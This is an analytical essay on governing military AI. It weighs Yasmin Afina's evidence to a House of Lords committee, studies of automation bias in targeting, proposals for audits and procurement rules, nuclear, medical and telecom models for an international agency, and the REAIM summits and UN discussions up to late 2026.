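Afina thinks the right amount of human control depends on the context. In a crowded city, or wherever an attack might cause disproportionate civilian casualties, human involvement may be necessary to comply with the law. In other situations, events may move so fast that human slowness is "more of a liability for legal compliance". She thinks designers should first ask whether a task is worth giving to AI.

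If it is, she wants an interface that people without a computing background can use, and she gave the committee two ideas. The first, from a company that makes targeting software, was an on-screen prompt that freezes all decision-making until an operator says whether the target is lawful. The second was a set of adjustable parameters, as in a map app, which combines live traffic with timetables, proposes a route and lets the user change it. A commander could similarly filter the data and see how the proposals change.

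Automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine, is a problem for both ideas. Boulanin mentioned it as a reason why a human supervisor may not be enough. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something close to the freezing prompt. In two experiments, more than 500 people took simulated control of an armed drone. They saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then one of the images again without its mark, and had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could keep or change their answer. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision most of the time, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final answers were right only about 50 per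 cent of the time, no better than chance.

These people had more protection than the prompt gives, because they committed to a judgment before they saw the machine's assessment. But they were not trained officers and had only a fading memory to go on, so some deference was reasonable. A targeting officer can look at other evidence, if there is time. +972 Magazine's *"Lavender"* (2024) reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that they spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender program marked for attack in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputes this account and says its analysts examine each target independently.

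So a freezing prompt can guarantee that somebody clicks without ensuring that they check the target. It would be more effective if it asked the officer to name a source that Lamplight had not used. The army could also insert known false targets into the list, as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, and measure how many its officers catch.

Afina suggested that users of the map app could filter out data they did not need at first, but this could hide data that would have raised a doubt. An officer under pressure to produce targets can also lower the threshold until there are enough. Developers should therefore lock some settings, such as the list of protected sites, and record every change to the rest.

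### Lord Houghton's challenge

Lord Houghton asked why a person should have to approve each attack. If a fully autonomous system contains no black box, and constant evaluation has shown the risk of a breach to be acceptable, he argued that a minister's decision to let it act in certain circumstances is a human delegation like any other, since ministers authorise lethal force all the time. He added that people are probably as prone to error as the machine.

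Ovink replied that this was "a very big 'if'". Civilian developers can often test a system in conditions close to those in which it will be used, but it is hard to imagine a test that would show how a weapon will behave in a real battle. He agreed that the minister would be legally responsible, but questioned how far people can fairly be held accountable for a weapon's behaviour that they could not have foreseen. When Lord Grocott remarked that a bayonet may fail too, Ovink pointed out that it fails in only a few ways, which its user can anticipate.

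Afina conceded more to Houghton. She said there would always be a human accountable, so accountability was "not necessarily the question", and that the choice depended on weighing risks against benefits in each context. On this view some delegation can be lawful, and the Phalanx firing at missiles over open sea comes close to Houghton's case. But she was too confident about accountability. The state remains responsible for a breach, but if the minister, the commander and the developer all acted in good faith, there may be nobody to convict. Houghton's argument works for a narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly, but it is much weaker for Lamplight, because no test range can reproduce the conditions in a city a year from now.

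### From legal duty to procurement

Two papers that Afina co-wrote turn the general duty into specific requests that officials can make. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), written with her UNIDIR colleague Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists questions to ask about data: who collected it and why, how it has been processed and stored, whether it has been sold, and which models have already been trained on it. These questions matter because armies increasingly use commercial or social media data, whose origins they often cannot trace. The paper suggests testing datasets in a secure, isolated environment, setting clear terms in contracts and possibly appointing a chief AI data officer. It also proposes establishing benchmarks but does not set any, so the buyer of Lamplight would know what to ask but not which answers should stop the purchase.

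*The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), published in May 2025, addresses how to put such principles into practice. Afina and Persi Paoli complain that initiatives acknowledge how technical the subject is but consistently leave out how regulation will work. They propose using tools that armed forces already have, including procurement guidelines, operating procedures, logbooks and after-action reports. They also suggest that each state may need a dedicated body to coordinate oversight, like the national authorities that the European Union's AI Act requires for civilian systems. Such a body could house the independent audit that Afina left open in 2023, though they expect secrecy and staff shortages to get in the way.

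The logbooks may be the most useful of these tools. If Lamplight's logs showed that officers had approved 998 of its last 1,000 proposals, spending a few seconds on each, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that the officers were exercising any control.

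## Who should set the rules, and on what model

Auditors can read an army's logbooks only if someone has the authority to demand them. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres both backed a new international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. In June of that year, Afina and Lewis replied that the nuclear model would not work "at all well". They wrote about AI in general and did not discuss weapons that use it, so their argument needs some adjusting before it applies to armies.

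### The case against a nuclear-style agency

Afina and Lewis's first premise is that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. By contrast, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and fear of nuclear war drove states to found the IAEA in 1957 and later to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They thought that talk of extinction from AI drew attention away from documented harms, which fall mostly on ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups.

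Afina had made the same complaint in her July 2022 comment, where she listed biased training text, disinformation and the erosion of minority languages as harms. She also warned that if only science-fiction machines count as alarming, governments and companies can ignore everything below that threshold. Her example was China's view that the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" covers only fully autonomous weapons.

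The second premise is that the technology depends on physical materials that can be controlled. A nuclear bomb needs special materials, such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90 per cent, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software and has many uses besides dangerous ones. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style inspections would fail for AI because there is no comparable material to find or withhold.

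Evidence of danger matters less than they suggest, because it did not bring nuclear weapons under control until the rival powers had a shared interest in controlling them. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. On the same account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

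Their writing about AI has also aged. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The test was easier than a real attack because safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave some extra access. The evidence on biology is more mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices real laboratory tasks and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of them, though the models tested are now old.

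There is now hard evidence of dangerous capabilities, at least in hacking, but this is far from evidence that AI could end humanity. Afina and Lewis wanted people to consider the larger risks step by step as evidence came in. By that standard, the case for controlling the most capable models is stronger than in 2023.

### Chips, and models anyone can download

Afina and Lewis conceded that training an AI model can require supercomputers, but they gave the point little weight. Three months earlier, Afina had told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that only a handful of companies had the computing power for highly advanced work. Computing power is a physical bottleneck because few firms make the most advanced chips and a large training run needs a great many of them. An agency could register chip sales, count the chips in data centres and require owners to declare large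 runs.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them propose controls on chips. One, by Baker, concludes that checking compliance might be no harder than in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on hardware. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find than uranium. They also get past export controls. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers with its chips were probably being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

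The larger difficulty comes after training. A finished model is a file of numbers, and a trillion of them at one byte each fit on a portable drive. Some developers publish that file, making the model "open-weight", and nobody can then recall the copies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

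An agency that restrained only the leading American companies would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months. One that included China could do more, since Chinese developers need chips too, but no inspection technique will solve the political problem of getting China to join. Afina and Lewis were right that nobody can contain a published model, but they were too quick to say the same of models that nobody has trained yet.

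Their conclusion holds up better for military AI. The NSA's courier detector ran on phone records in 2012 and needed no advanced AI chips, so chip inspections would not have detected it. The IAEA's remit would also be a problem, because its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material to make them, while the recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals. An AI agency with the same remit would inspect civilian data centres but not the great powers' target lists.

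Hatz's main reply to critics of the nuclear analogy is that most of its uses do not involve copying an institution. It gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between states, helps them avoid plans that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. On this view, finding out that a nuclear policy would not transfer is also a lesson, so Afina and Lewis were using the analogy while arguing against it. Hatz's review also covers nuclear power regulation, which requires operators to demonstrate that risks stay below a set limit. Afina wants something similar for AI, although she takes the idea from medicine.

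### Medicines, climate science and radio

Afina told the Lords that Chatham House was exploring the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration. A developer would release a product in stages, auditors would keep looking for side effects after release, and the regulator could withdraw it if things went wrong. An army could introduce Lamplight, the invented targeting program from the previous section, in similar stages. It might first run the program on records of past campaigns, then alongside human analysts without acting on its output, and then in a single headquarters. This approach suits software better than a single approval because the program and the city where it is used both change.

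Two parts of the medical model transfer badly to military AI. The first is its reliance on patients who consent to a drug trial and doctors who report what happens to them. People who live next to a wrongly chosen target have not consented, and nobody counts the mistake unless somebody investigates the strike. The second is an outside regulator, the FDA, which can refuse a company permission to sell. A defence ministry that buys, tests and uses its own system has no such regulator above it unless the state creates one.

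Afina and Lewis also suggested an international body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research so that governments can negotiate from the same facts. Such a body would help with civilian AI, but a military panel would have little to assess because armies keep the error rates of their targeting software secret, unlike climate scientists, who publish their data. Even a modest UN role in civilian AI is contentious. In November 2026 a UN committee voted only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

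Their third model was the International Telecommunication Union, where states agree technical standards and revise the radio regulations at regular conferences. Afina and Lewis liked it because the rules can keep up with the technology. States cooperate there largely because two countries broadcasting on the same frequency both lose the signal. An army gets no comparable benefit from telling its rivals how its software ranks targets. A standards body might still agree on something narrower, such as a common electronic marker for hospitals, since every army wants the enemy to recognise its own hospitals.

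### "Slow AI"

The Lords hearing came just after Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Afina thought six months was far too short to write the safety standards they wanted, because specialists had worked on the problem for years without solving it. She preferred "slow AI", a more gradual pace that would leave time for testing, building in legal requirements and consulting more people. It would also let governments reconsider their relationship with the few companies able to do the most powerful research.

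Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, called this "pie in the sky" because developers have no interest in slowing down. Afina replied that liability and regulation could give them a reason to. That works within one country, but if Britain alone penalised developers for rushing, they could move the work elsewhere, which Lisvane later called "jurisdiction shopping".

Lord Fairfax asked whether an AI arms race was inevitable. Afina did not think so, but she was "quite sceptical" that states would restrain themselves, and expected others to copy the experimental software reportedly in use in Ukraine. Boulanin disliked the phrase "arms race" and described a competition for data, trained people and chips. He added that the military already moves slowly because a weapon has to pass legal review before an army can field it. Legal review causes less delay when armies buy from civilian firms, which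 profit from releasing products early, or when they need something for a war already under way.

More testing may not slow anybody down, either. Hatz's review includes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in the same model. "Slow AI" would mean something only if somebody had the power to stop a system that fails its tests, and if rivals had some assurance that the others were stopping too.

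### Consulting more widely

Afina told the Lords that a slower pace would leave room for an inclusive discussion among governments, companies and civil society. At UNIDIR she helped to organise such a discussion, a meeting of experts that the institute and Microsoft held in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Afina and Persi Paoli, describes the meeting, where participants chose six priorities: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, the management of a system over its whole life, and the risk of destabilisation.

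Some of these led to specific tasks. Because universal definitions seemed unachievable, UNIDIR was to maintain a lexicon of how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control". The experts also wanted "red lines" for unacceptable uses, including uses of any future AI as generally capable as people. They insisted that these be based on evidence and warned against exaggerated fears, much as Afina had in 2022.

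They argued that companies should take part because much of the research and money is in the private sector. That is true, but companies also have something to sell. Microsoft supplies armed forces and helps fund the UNIDIR programme that runs these discussions. This doesn't discredit the results, but it is a reason to keep companies out of the final decision on rules that bind them.

The Netherlands and South Korea also organised regional consultations for governments in 2024, which Afina attended and wrote up in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*. Delegates met in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online for Europe and North America. Before each in-person meeting, they spent a day on forecasting exercises about problems such as buying surveillance systems from abroad or making a fast decision in a crisis.

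Governments in all regions saw military benefits in AI, wanted it to comply with international law and ethics, and considered human involvement important for accountability. They also favoured consulting companies and researchers, continuing regional talks, and training more people. They differed in their local conditions, legal traditions, resources, ranking of risks and preferred outcome. Latin American governments, which worry more about organised crime than about war with their neighbours, gave more weight to human rights law. African governments generally gave priority to a regional instrument and wanted the international rules kept general. European and North American governments were split between binding and voluntary rules.

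Afina says such differences are not harmful in themselves and may even be desirable. That is reasonable when they reflect local conditions, since a country fighting smugglers needs different guidance from one preparing for a naval war. It is less convincing when governments disagree about the outcome they want. Some wanted a treaty on military AI, some wanted to deal with autonomous weapons first, and others thought existing law was enough, so better coordination will not satisfy them all.

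The second round took place in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. UNIDIR added a tabletop exercise in which participants decided what assurances to demand before buying electronic warfare equipment, drone swarms for surveillance, and decision-support software. They then had to respond to an incident. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) that more states now had national strategies, particularly in Africa, and that participants wanted commanders' screens to show civilians and estimates of collateral damage.

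The talks also showed that states can all endorse "responsible AI" while disagreeing about what "responsible" means. Several states, particularly in Latin America, objected to treating greater lethality as an opportunity. Others thought modern warfare made it responsible to adopt AI, provided they did so lawfully. Both of Afina's reports mostly attribute opinions to "a number of states", so it is hard to tell how many governments hold each view.

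### Rules that armies set for themselves

In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) note that treaties are difficult to negotiate and ask what armed forces can do in the meantime. They examine eight kinds of internal tool: national strategies, research funding, procurement, doctrine, operating procedures, rules of engagement, training and the retirement of old systems.

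Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, are probably the most powerful of these. They could allow software to flag a target but require a person to confirm it before a lethal attack. They could confine an autonomous weapon to a set area, or make it stop after a set time unless an operator checks in. A warship facing a swarm of drones might need to act without human confirmation, and the rules could then allow only a higher level of command to authorize this. An army can adopt these rules without another state's agreement.

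A rich army may sell or donate an outdated AI program to a poorer one, and the program would still behave as it was trained to in a different war. Persi Paoli and Afina want it retrained and revalidated first. Their proposals on retiring such programs are among the few that discuss this problem.

The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the quality of internal rules varies between states, and that armies harmonise them only as far as this brings military advantage. Such rules also leave each army to judge itself. They are worth having while the treaty talks continue, but they will help most in armies that already want to comply.

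### Summits and the General Assembly

The consultations fed into the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a non-binding document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) and Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, compare their support:

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
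|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | nearly 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | around 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | no | no |

Of the 85 states that attended the third summit, 40 had endorsed its document by late February, and five more had by July. The hosts did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Kenya will hold a fourth summit in April 2027.

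Afina reports that many states that did not sign the Seoul document kept attending the consultations, where they explained why. Some Latin American governments feared that the document's reference to nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Others had no national policy to compare the text with. A significant number wanted formal negotiations to stay in the United Nations, because the procedure there is clear and small delegations would not have to follow a separate process.

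The same two countries also sponsored a UN track, which Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) trace in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*. In 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report (Resolution 79/239). A year later, it scheduled informal discussions of that report in Geneva for 15–17 June 2026 (Resolution 80/58).

The United States voted against the second resolution and did not attend the discussions in Geneva. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the ideas raised ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on measures, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones. Participants also discussed software that only advises commanders. Marta Bo (2026) of the Asser Institute, a Dutch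 centre for international law, welcomed this as a broadening of the debate. Afina had asked the Lords for the same broadening three years earlier.

Vestner and Cleobury (2026) explain in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* that most states at the meeting wanted a new UN process. China, which had voted for the resolution, supported one, and Russia, which had voted against it, was willing to talk if every decision required consensus. With a majority in the General Assembly, the resolution's sponsors could set up a working group without the United States or Russia, but the group would then be writing guidance for armies whose governments had rejected the process. Requiring consensus might bring both countries in, but either could then block any result, as can happen in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

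The presidents of the two leading AI powers, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). China's account of the talks was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

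This resembles Cold War nuclear diplomacy more than the broad participation Afina favours. Bessent's wording is wide enough to cover targeting software as well as autonomous weapons, which would suit her. But "involved" is a very low standard, which an officer could meet by spending a few seconds approving each name on a list. Neither government has said how it would check what the other's officers do.
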